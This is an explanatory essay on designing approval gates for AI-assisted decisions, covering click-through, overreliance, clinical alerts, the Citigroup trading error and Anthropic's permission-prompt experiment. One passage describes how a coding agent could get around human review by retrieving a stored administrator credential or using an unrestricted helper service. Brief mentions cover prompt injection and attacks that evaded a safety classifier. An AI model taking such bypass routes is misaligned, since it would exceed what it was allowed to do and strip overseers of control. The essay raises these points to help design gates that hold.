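# Deliberation gates in AI-assisted decisions: why people click through them and how to build one that works

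## What a deliberation gate is and when its friction is real

A deliberation gate is a step in an interface that a person must complete before a decision takes effect, designed to make that person think about the decision. In AI-assisted work, the gate usually sits between a recommendation and its consequences. An AI system proposes to refuse a loan, pay an insurance claim or delete a folder of files, and nothing happens until a person, called the reviewer, approves. The gate may be a confirmation box, a waiting period, a form with a field for reasons or a second person's signature.

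Many gates of this sort do not work because a reviewer can complete them by reflex, without considering the question, which is called click-through. A step adds only nominal friction if a person can complete it this way, even if it takes time or a click. Friction is real when even the easiest way to complete the step requires considering the decision.

"Deliberation gate" is a descriptive name, not an established research term. Kaliber Group, a marketing agency, uses it for the points at which its staff approve advertising campaigns prepared by AI. Researchers instead write about cognitive forcing functions, design friction, and "positive" or "productive" friction, and they don't all mean the same thing. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta (2025) reserve "friction" for resistance that encourages reflection, as opposed to mere obstacles to use, and concede that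 the word is not yet standard. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the term more broadly, to include the caution under ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to verify what they read and the rule that Tesla drivers hold the wheel while the car steers itself. The caution isn't a gate because it doesn't block anything. The steering-wheel rule does impose a condition, but drivers can meet it without thinking.

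### From interlocks to AI advice

The oldest idea in this family is the forcing function, which the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman describes in *The Design of Everyday Things* as a constraint on action in which failure at one stage prevents the next step. For example, a car will not start without its key. Norman takes three varieties from safety engineering. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order, as when opening a microwave oven's door cuts the power. A lock-in keeps an operation going until the user has done something else first, as when a program will not close until the user saves the work or declines to. A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. Norman's example is the ground-level gate in the stairwells of American public buildings, which is there because people fleeing a fire tend to keep running down into the basement.

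These devices constrain what people do without making them think. The oven's interlock is meant to protect even a cook who isn't paying attention. Norman admits that he now usually exits a program without saving first, because he knows the save prompt will appear and he can save from there. This does no harm, because the prompt is there to get the file saved. If it were meant to make him stop and think, the same habit would defeat it.

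Norman's book, first published in 1988, found readers in medicine. PSNet's entry on *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), on a US government site for patient safety, recommends it as an introduction to the role of design in that field. But in clinical reasoning, "forcing" came to mean a mental habit rather than a lock. Croskerry's *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that emergency doctors learn to catch their own diagnostic errors through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. Some of the strategies were universal, others generic, and the most specific dealt with known pitfalls in clinical reasoning.

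Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, put both senses on one scale. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, so that errors with them cannot occur there. Explicit if-then rules come next, and then simple encouragement. They describe cognitive forcing functions as rules that clinicians must consciously apply. This is a serious weakness, because a doctor who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis has little reason to apply the rule. Biases tend to act unconsciously, they note, and doctors who know about them may still not believe that they are vulnerable.

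In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions and built the forcing back into the interface. They define a cognitive forcing function as an intervention at the moment of decision that disrupts quick, rule-of-thumb reasoning and so causes the person to analyse the case. It can be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out, or a request to rule out an alternative explicitly. In their experiment, such designs reduced the acceptance of wrong AI advice but did not eliminate it. In Norman's terms, a cognitive forcing function is a forcing function whose required action is meant to be reasoning. But even if software withholds the next screen until every item on a checklist is ticked, a person can tick the items without reading them.

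### The errors at issue, and two kinds of stop

A deliberation gate should prevent overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI recommendation. Automation bias is a habit that leads to overreliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses an older definition of automation bias by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, in which people treat the automated result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

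Suppose an AI system marks a claim for water damage as covered, so the claims handler never opens the plumber's report. That is automation bias, whether or not the claim is actually covered. If the report describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and the handler approves payment, that is overreliance.

Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, also make mistakes by overruling accurate outputs. Judging a gate therefore requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. The catch rate alone is not enough, because a useless reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect one.

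The usual terms for how firmly a system blocks an action come from hospital software. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss alone. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* describes prompts that appear when a doctor orders two tests that yield the same information. In the soft version, the doctor can go ahead anyway, in some systems without recording a reason. A hard stop is a block that can be lifted only by a substantial further action or by another person. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a potentially dangerous order that a doctor can continue only after consulting an expert such as a pharmacist. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) use a narrower definition in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, counting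 only blocks that are absolute or that a third party must override.

Not everyone defines a hard stop this narrowly. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert the prescriber must respond to before moving on, so a box with "yes" and "no" would qualify. The narrower definition is more useful to a designer because it distinguishes alerts that need only a click from those that require a phone call.

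Going ahead despite a warning is called an override, and it may be sensible. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding by van der Sijs and colleagues that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many such alerts have no clinical relevance, so these rates don't measure carelessness. Firmer blocks can also cause problems. The same review mentions an alert, close to a hard stop, that led to clinically important delays in treatment. Even a firm block doesn't ensure that anyone reconsiders the decision, because a doctor can phone the pharmacist and get the order released without rethinking it.

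### The two-part test

Norman's devices block an action without requiring thought. Croskerry's strategies require thought but block nothing. A deliberation gate has to do both, which gives a test with two conditions. A gate is unavoidable only if:

- (a) no route leads around it, and
- (b) the cheapest way through it requires the thinking.

A bypass is any way for a person or an AI system to reach the same outcome without going through the gate. Norman's history of the dead man's switch gives examples. The switch stops a train or a lawn mower when the operator lets go, and some operators tied it down or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that require moderate pressure, repeated presses and releases, or replies to queries. Norman adds that many people will deliberately disable a forcing function that is a nuisance in normal use. Condition (a) therefore depends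 partly on how much the gate annoys the people who face it every day.

"Cheapest" in condition (b) means taking the least of the reviewer's time and attention. To apply the condition, a designer can imagine a tired reviewer who wants an empty queue and work out the least they could do to get through the gate. The designer also needs to specify what "the thinking" is for each gate. In the water-damage case, it is comparing the plumber's report with the policy's exclusions. A puzzle or a sum would slow the handler down and demand thought, but not about the claim.

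The two-part test is narrower than Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, which requires the overseer to have causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Those conditions mostly concern the person, while the test concerns the step. The test also assumes that a rejection takes effect, which the causal power condition makes explicit. Sterz and colleagues call a malfunctioning stop button a pseudo-option. If the insurer pays the claim whichever button the handler presses, there is no gate to assess. A gate can pass the two-part test and still let errors through, because people can consider a case properly and get it wrong.

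Gates fail the test in different ways. Take a company whose coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, prepares changes to a live service. Before the reviewer sees a request, she must enter which version of the software should be running, and the approval goes through only if the agent's request matches. The review is real, because she cannot enter the version without thinking about the change. But the gate fails on (a), because the agent can bypass the review by using its account to retrieve a stored administrator credential or to get an unrestricted helper service to act for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of these indirect paths and advises operators to attempt the forbidden action from the agent's ordinary account and check that the system refuses it.

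The North Carolina study describes a prompt with the opposite fault. A state law, the STOP Act, limits opioid prescriptions, and prescribers told interviewers about an on-screen question on whether they were complying with it, which they answered by ticking "yes" or "no". Even if the record system is the only place to write the prescription, so that nobody can avoid the question, the easiest way through is to tick "yes", which doesn't require looking at the patient or the dose. The prompt may be useful as a reminder of the law, but it fails (b) as a deliberation gate.

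Permission prompts in AI coding tools can fail when programmers tire of them and either click through them or switch them off. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many requests click "approve" reflexively. It also describes the permission settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which range from a prompt before every dangerous action to no gates.

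A bare approval button fails (b) from the day it is installed. Conscientious reviewers with time to spare can hide this for a while because they choose to do the extra work of deliberating, so the gate may seem to decay only later. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which deals with the automated steps that bring new software into use, warns that pressure to release quickly can turn a manual approval into rubber-stamping and make it redundant. Habituation, the weakening of a response to a recurring signal, also makes rubber-stamping more likely.

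### A running example

Reviewers often lack time to spare. In an example with invented figures, a reviewer at an insurer receives 200 AI recommendations a day to pay or refuse a claim. Eight of them (4%) are wrong, and nothing on the screen distinguishes these from the rest. She needs five minutes to review a claim carefully, which means opening the file, reading the policy and checking the evidence.

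Carefully reviewing all 200 claims would take 1,000 minutes, and her working day has 480. She could carefully review 96 if she took no breaks. To finish all 200, she can spend at most 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each, less than half the five minutes a careful review needs.

The insurer's current gate is a box marked "I have reviewed this claim" and a button to approve. If the reviewer approves every recommendation, at three seconds a claim, she finishes all 200 in ten minutes and gets 192 right. She reaches 96% accuracy without any thought, but her catch rate is zero. If she rejected six of the eight wrong recommendations, her catch rate would be 75%; if she also rejected twelve of the 192 correct ones, her false rejection rate would be a little over 6%.

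Even if the box meets condition (a) because no claim can be paid by another route, it fails condition (b). A gate that required five minutes of thought on every claim would fix this, but it would leave 104 claims undecided at the end of each day, and the insurer would soon have to create a way to bypass it.

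## Find out why people click through the confirmation you have

Repetition dulls attention, but four other causes would probably make the insurer's box fail on the first claim the reviewer ever handles. People usually blame click-through on fatigue, and a designer who blames it alone will cut the number of prompts. People may well click through the ones that are left.

### Causes that act before any repetition

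The insurer's reviewer approves every claim with the same click, whether it is sound or is the slow leak, so she can be ready to click before the claim has loaded.

Approving is also the quickest way to empty her queue, which is what she wants. A rejection tends to create work, because someone has to write down a reason, answer the customer and perhaps defend the decision to a manager. Similarly, when a coding agent stops for permission, the programmer can approve and let it carry on with the job, but if he refuses, he has to work out what it should do instead.

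Many prompts lack the information a person needs to judge. The insurer's box appears next to a recommendation, but the reviewer has to open other files to see the policy and the plumber's report. A prompt to delete a folder may show the folder's name but nothing about its contents. Someone who reads such a prompt carefully can hardly judge better than someone who doesn't read it.

Finally, checking seems to take more time than it is worth. In the running example, one recommendation in 25 is wrong and a careful review takes five minutes. Even a reviewer who never misses an error spends 125 minutes, on average, for each one she finds, and 24 of those 25 reviews end with her approving what she would have approved anyway. She spends her own time on the reviews but the insurer gets the savings, and she may never hear about a bad claim she approved.

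### Do people choose to click through?

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour is a choice. One account attributes overreliance to cognitive bias, drawing on dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful analysis. On this view, people accept an AI system's answer as a mental shortcut, and the answer then anchors their judgement. An explanation beside the answer can increase overreliance because its mere presence increases trust. People overrely by default, on this account, so an interface has to interrupt them. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs come from this tradition.

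In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI, and choose whichever seems better to them. Engaging means solving the task alone or checking the AI's answer, which takes time and effort. Relying on the AI takes almost no time or effort, but it means accepting the AI's mistakes.

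A simple inequality captures the idea, although it is not a formula from the paper. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *B* what the reviewer personally gains by catching it, and *C* the cost of the check to her. She checks when

*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*.

She estimates all four herself before she looks. A bare prompt makes *q* small because there is little to find in it. An employer who never tells reviewers about their mistakes makes *B* small.

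The two accounts lead to different predictions about explanations and rewards. If bias alone causes overreliance, an explanation should leave it unchanged or increase it, however easy the explanation is to follow, and a larger reward should make little difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when they made checking much easier than doing the task unaided, and that a larger reward would also reduce it.

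They tested this with mazes. Participants recruited online had to pick the true exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong in one maze out of five. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the drawn route made no detectable difference in small mazes or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected an effect. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. A second study replaced the drawing with written directions for the same route ("left, up, right" and so on). Participants had to map each word onto the maze, and they accepted more wrong answers than participants who had the drawing. In an exploratory comparison, the written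 directions did no better than no explanation.

That result suggests that adding information to a prompt may not be enough to fix it. The written directions contained everything a participant needed to catch the error, but they were tedious to use.

Another variant coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and average overreliance in that group was 0%. The group had only 15 people and the researchers had registered no hypothesis in advance, so this is weak evidence of what a larger group would do. The evidence on rewards is stronger. In that test, 114 people attempted the largest mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when the bonus was higher.

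These results count against the idea that overreliance is inevitable. They don't rule out bias, because the weighing that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe is subconscious, and a person can take mental shortcuts more often when little is at stake. The mazes also favored the cost-benefit account, because each had one right answer and each wrong explanation contained a visible fault. A recommendation to refuse a loan may rest on a plausible but false reason, and no way of displaying that reason will reveal that it is false.

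The cost-benefit account is still more useful to a designer because it points to things a designer can change. It also covers cognitive forcing functions, the rival account's preferred remedy, which Vasconcelos and colleagues treat as another way to change costs. Condition (b) of the two-part test, that the easiest way through must require the thinking, is also a cost-benefit condition.

### One dangerous command per session

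Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment much closer to real work than mazes are. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier did better than people.

A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment the vendor had set up, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the text on the screen had changed.

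The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110.

Testers did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. One would expect a drop of that size from fatigue or habituation. But reducing the number of prompts could not have fixed this gate, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874.

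Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random. The people who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Even early in a session, professional testers had presumably already dismissed thousands of dialog boxes elsewhere, and they may have brought the habit with them.

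The cost-benefit account can explain why so many testers missed a clearly dangerous command, even though it was only one line long. Testers had to decide whether to read each prompt before knowing what it contained. The dangerous prompt looked like the routine ones before it, so they had just as little reason to expect that reading it would help. The danger was obvious only to testers who read the command, whereas the blue line in the maze study was visible at a glance.

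Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so their habit of approving doesn't extend to everything the tool shows them.

It is uncertain how far the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers had no stake in the code, which probably made them more careless than a programmer with a live database to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption. The difference matters because someone who can't read shell commands can't judge the prompt. Anthropic gives no false rejection rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier.

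Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, it published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, and it advertises longer unsupervised runs as a benefit. It compared its classifier only with the existing prompt. A gate that displayed the command's consequences, or required a response that varied with the command, might have done much better than 13.6%, so the failure of this prompt doesn't show that human review must fail.

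Some weaker evidence from real work points the same way. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own code, but they had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

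In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of a separate claim about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

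Anthropic says it strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private, after Apollo Research found attacks that got past it. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a list of what has changed, and a person who has to approve that command needs the same list.

### Requiring an answer

A common response to click-through is to make people do more than dismiss the prompt. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this in a hospital's computerised ordering system. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination well known to raise the risk of serious bleeding.

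The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts and followed them from August 2006 to December 2007. The control group received a commercial alert that displayed a warning and required no response. The other group received a customised alert that required them to pause and enter a "reason for override", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The researchers expected this requirement to make dangerous combinations significantly less likely.

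The customised alert, which required an answer, did not do better than the passive one. Strom and colleagues counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians gave a desirable response to 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial does not show that requiring an answer did harm. It also does not rule out a moderate benefit, since the lower end of the interval corresponds to odds 31% lower. They concluded that designers cannot assume a new alert works and need to evaluate it.

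The trial had no group without an alert, so both alerts may have prevented some bad orders. It tested whether requiring a response added anything, and the form of that response may explain the disappointing result. Clinicians had to give a reason only if they overrode the alert, and by then they had already settled on the order and were defending it. If the system accepts any reason, the quickest way through is to enter one that sounds acceptable, which takes a little longer than a click but no more thought about the patient. In terms of the two-part test, the alert required a response without requiring deliberation.

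A firmer gate can change behaviour. A nearly hard stop did so when it blocked a different drug combination with warfarin, though it also delayed some treatment. But blocking an action is a different mechanism from making people justify themselves.

### 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but a few minutes later the bank was trying to sell shares worth thousands of times as much. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Their notices describe almost every cause of click-through. The trader was confirming their own order, not an AI recommendation, but the software put the same kind of gate between the decision and its effect.

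According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the error began with two neighbouring fields, one for the value of the basket in dollars and the other for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check. One field on the screen should have displayed the basket's value, but its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million units, and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million, saw it, and went on. Other fields had the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

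A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the other 646 were soft. The trader could press either of the two buttons, "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", without scrolling down, and one click on the first dismissed all 646 soft warnings. The PRA concluded that traders could easily "click through" such boxes, which limited the boxes' value as a control.

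Reading all 711 lines at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes, longer than the whole incident lasted. The most useful line should have shown that the order exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, but because of the missing price data, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

The hard blocks removed orders worth $248 billion. A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed a short table with the number of remaining orders and their combined value, about $196 billion. This was the figure the trader needed, and it was correct and more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". According to the FCA's timeline, the first box appeared at 08:56 and the orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader can't have spent more than about 40 seconds on both boxes.

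Further controls suspended most of what was left, and the algorithm sold the rest in small slices, which limited the damage. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and several European indices had dropped for a few minutes.

The trader may have been careless, or numb from years of pop-ups. The notices don't establish either, but a fresh and conscientious person would have faced the same faults in the gate. The first box buried the problem in a list that nobody could be expected to read. The second displayed the right number, but to someone who had just seen a false confirmation of the wrong one, and clicking "OK" would have accepted $58 million or $196 billion equally well. Better information alone was not enough. If the trader had been required to enter the intended value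 again before seeing the total, software could have compared the two.

The FCA judged that the most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. A hard block stops an order without requiring the trader to deliberate, so it suits orders that no trader on the desk could legitimately want.

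### Match the repair to the cause

The first step in finding the cause is to test a few reviewers without time pressure. They judge past cases whose right answers you know, including some where the recommendation was wrong, and see only what the gate displays. If they can't tell good recommendations from bad with all the time they want, the gate doesn't show enough information, and training or urging people to be careful won't help. If they can tell but miss the same kinds of error in ordinary work, the next step is to watch them work and ask what happens after they reject a recommendation.

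| What you find | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can't identify wrong recommendations from the screen, even without time pressure | The prompt lacks what they need | Show the deciding evidence and the consequence, such as the total value of the order or the contents of the folder |
| Reviewers can identify errors, but only after a long search | Checking costs more than it seems to return | Make the check cheaper by placing the claim beside the evidence that could refute it, and tell reviewers about the errors they catch and miss |
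| Reviewers have doubts and approve anyway | Approval is the shortest way to their goal | Make rejection as quick as approval, and give someone else the work that follows |
| Reviewers respond at the same speed to everything and can't recall the last case | The same click works whatever the content | Require a response that depends on the case |
| Reviewers catch errors early on and miss them later | Habituation or fatigue | Reduce and vary the prompts |
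| The action is one that nobody should ever approve | There is no real decision to make | Block it |

More than one row may apply, and the order of repairs matters. If a prompt lacks the evidence, requiring a more elaborate response will only make reviewers guess in more detail. The insurer could start by showing the plumber's finding next to the relevant exclusion. If this cut a careful review from five minutes to one, the reviewer could check all 200 claims in 200 minutes and would spend 25 minutes per error found instead of 125. She could still approve each claim in three seconds without reading either text, so the insurer would also have to replace the tick box.

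## Decide which decisions get a gate

Even a well-designed gate takes up time and leads to some wrong rejections, so a decision should get one only if the errors it stops cost more than that. For a single gate, the condition is

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

On the left, *p* is again the chance of a wrong recommendation, *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects because of the gate, and *L* is the loss each of those rejections avoids. On the right, *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the gate leads her to reject, and *W* is the loss from each of those rejections. Only what the gate adds counts towards *h*, so an error that an auditor would have found before any money left the account doesn't count.

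The organisation should count everyone's losses, including those of people outside it, unlike a reviewer deciding whether a check is worth her time. An insurer that counted only its own losses would put a gate on payments and none on refusals, because it is the customer who loses money when a claim is wrongly refused.

### The rule applied to 200 claims

Suppose the insurer filters its claims before the reviewer sees them. The filter picks out 20 of the day's 200 claims, perhaps those with gradual damage or a missing document, and these 20 contain six of the eight errors. All the figures in this example are invented. Each five-minute review costs $10. The gate leads the reviewer to catch 60% of wrong recommendations, which saves $1,000 each, and to reject 5% of correct ones, which costs $200 each in delay and rework.

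For the 20 claims, the benefit is 0.3 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $180 per claim, and the cost is $10 + 0.7 × 0.05 × $200 = $17.

| Claims behind the gate | Chance of error | Benefit per claim | Cost per claim | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that the filter picks | 30% | $180 | $17 | +$3,260 |
| The other 180 | 1.1% | about $7 | about $20 | −$2,380 |
| All 200 | 4% | $24 | about $20 | +$880 |

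The last row could mislead a manager who looks only at averages. A gate on all 200 claims seems worthwhile only because the gains on 20 of them outweigh the losses on the other 180. It would also require 1,000 minutes of review a day from someone who works 480.

With the gate on only the 20 claims, the reviewer spends 100 minutes on careful review and catches an average of 3.6 errors a day. If she clicked through all 200 claims by reflex and caught 14% of the errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught dangerous commands, she would catch 1.1. The selective gate still misses 4.4 errors a day, two of them in claims that nobody reviews.

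The gate on the 20 claims would save more than it costs even if *h* were only 6%, so the insurer doesn't need to know *h* precisely to justify it. Among the other 180, the gate would save more than it costs only on claims where an error would cost more than about $3,000, so the insurer should probably send those to the reviewer regardless of the filter's result.

A good filter can save a lot of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Accuracy alone can't explain that gap. Presumably, doubtful cases were easier to pick out in the system that needed less review.

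### Why a cheap click can still do harm

Considered alone, a reflex click appears to save more than it costs. Three seconds of the reviewer's time cost 10 cents at the same hourly rate. On the 180 low-risk claims, a click with a 14% catch rate would save about $1.56 per claim. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing also makes few false rejections. Adding the click to all these claims would earn the insurer a net $260 or so a day.

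But that calculation holds only if the extra clicks don't change how the reviewer handles the other 20 claims. Those 20 contain six errors worth $1,000 each, so each percentage point of *h* on them is worth $60 a day. If 180 routine clicks made her a little quicker to approve, and *h* on the important claims fell from 60% to 55%, the insurer would lose $300 a day, more than it gains from the extra clicks. When estimating the value of a new gate, a designer should therefore subtract the resulting loss from any fall in the catch rate at the other gates.

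People can also respond to too many gates by switching them all off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In those sessions, *h* is zero for every prompt, including the few that mattered.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Ga​ting safe decisions also makes errors a smaller share of what the reviewer checks. Almost one in three of the claims she gets from the filter is wrong, compared with one in 25 if everything is gated. In visual search experiments, people looking for an object in cluttered scenes are more likely to miss it when fewer of the scenes contain it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it suggests that the reviewer would miss a larger share of the errors if everything were gated.

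In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search displays somewhat like luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), where participants looked for tools among toys, birds and clothes. They missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

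The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Fifty of the 100 showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of those. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

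People may miss very rare targets much more often. In a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) extended the finding to drivers' brief glimpses of rare road hazards.

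Researchers have several explanations for why people miss targets more often when they are rare. People may stop searching sooner because they expect to find nothing, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose boredom as another cause. They interrupted 60 people during long searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

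The obvious remedies for missing rare cases have a poor record. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. A second reader reduced the effect in some experiments but not in others. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show how extra reviewers can make things worse. When students sorted pictures of blood cells and only 10% were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven missed even more, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

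Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by adding displays with known targets and telling people afterwards where the target had been. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and it depended on the known targets closely resembling the real ones. A filter goes further because it makes errors more common in the batch the reviewer has to judge.

Reading an insurance claim is slower than scanning a picture, so these percentages may not carry over to it. If the direction does carry over, *h* isn't a fixed property of a gate. At an *h* of 60%, a gate on all 200 claims was worthwhile on average. It stops being worthwhile once *h* falls below 49%, a proportionally smaller drop than the radiologists' fall in catch rate from 88% to 70%. A lower *f* may offset some of the loss, because people who expect few errors also raise fewer false alarms. In the mammography study, false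 positives were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Keeping reviewers attentive also costs more as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay required rises sharply as errors become rarer, because almost everything reviewers check is right.

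### Show the right thing, or make the action reversible

A decision that fails the rule can still have some protection. One option is a better display, which can prevent errors without stopping anybody.

Doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient because they have the wrong record open. Hospitals have tried making them type the patient's initials or record number before each order. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied a gentler measure in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. Staff in a Boston emergency department photographed patients at registration, and the picture then appeared at the top of the record. Among 2,558,746 orders, there were 186 apparent wrong-patient orders per 100,000 without a photograph and 133 with one. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of such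 an order were 43% lower with a photograph. The cameras and accessories cost less than $1,600.

At 186 errors per 100,000 orders, a gate on every order would interrupt clinicians more than 500 times for each error. The photograph takes almost no time to look at and blocks no correct orders, so *c* and *f* are both close to zero.

Nobody assigned the photographs at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the sickest patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders, which should have lowered the error rate in the group without photographs. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, later found 40% lower adjusted odds of these errors among children in hospital who had photographs, again without randomisation. Both teams counted orders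 that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten, so the figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

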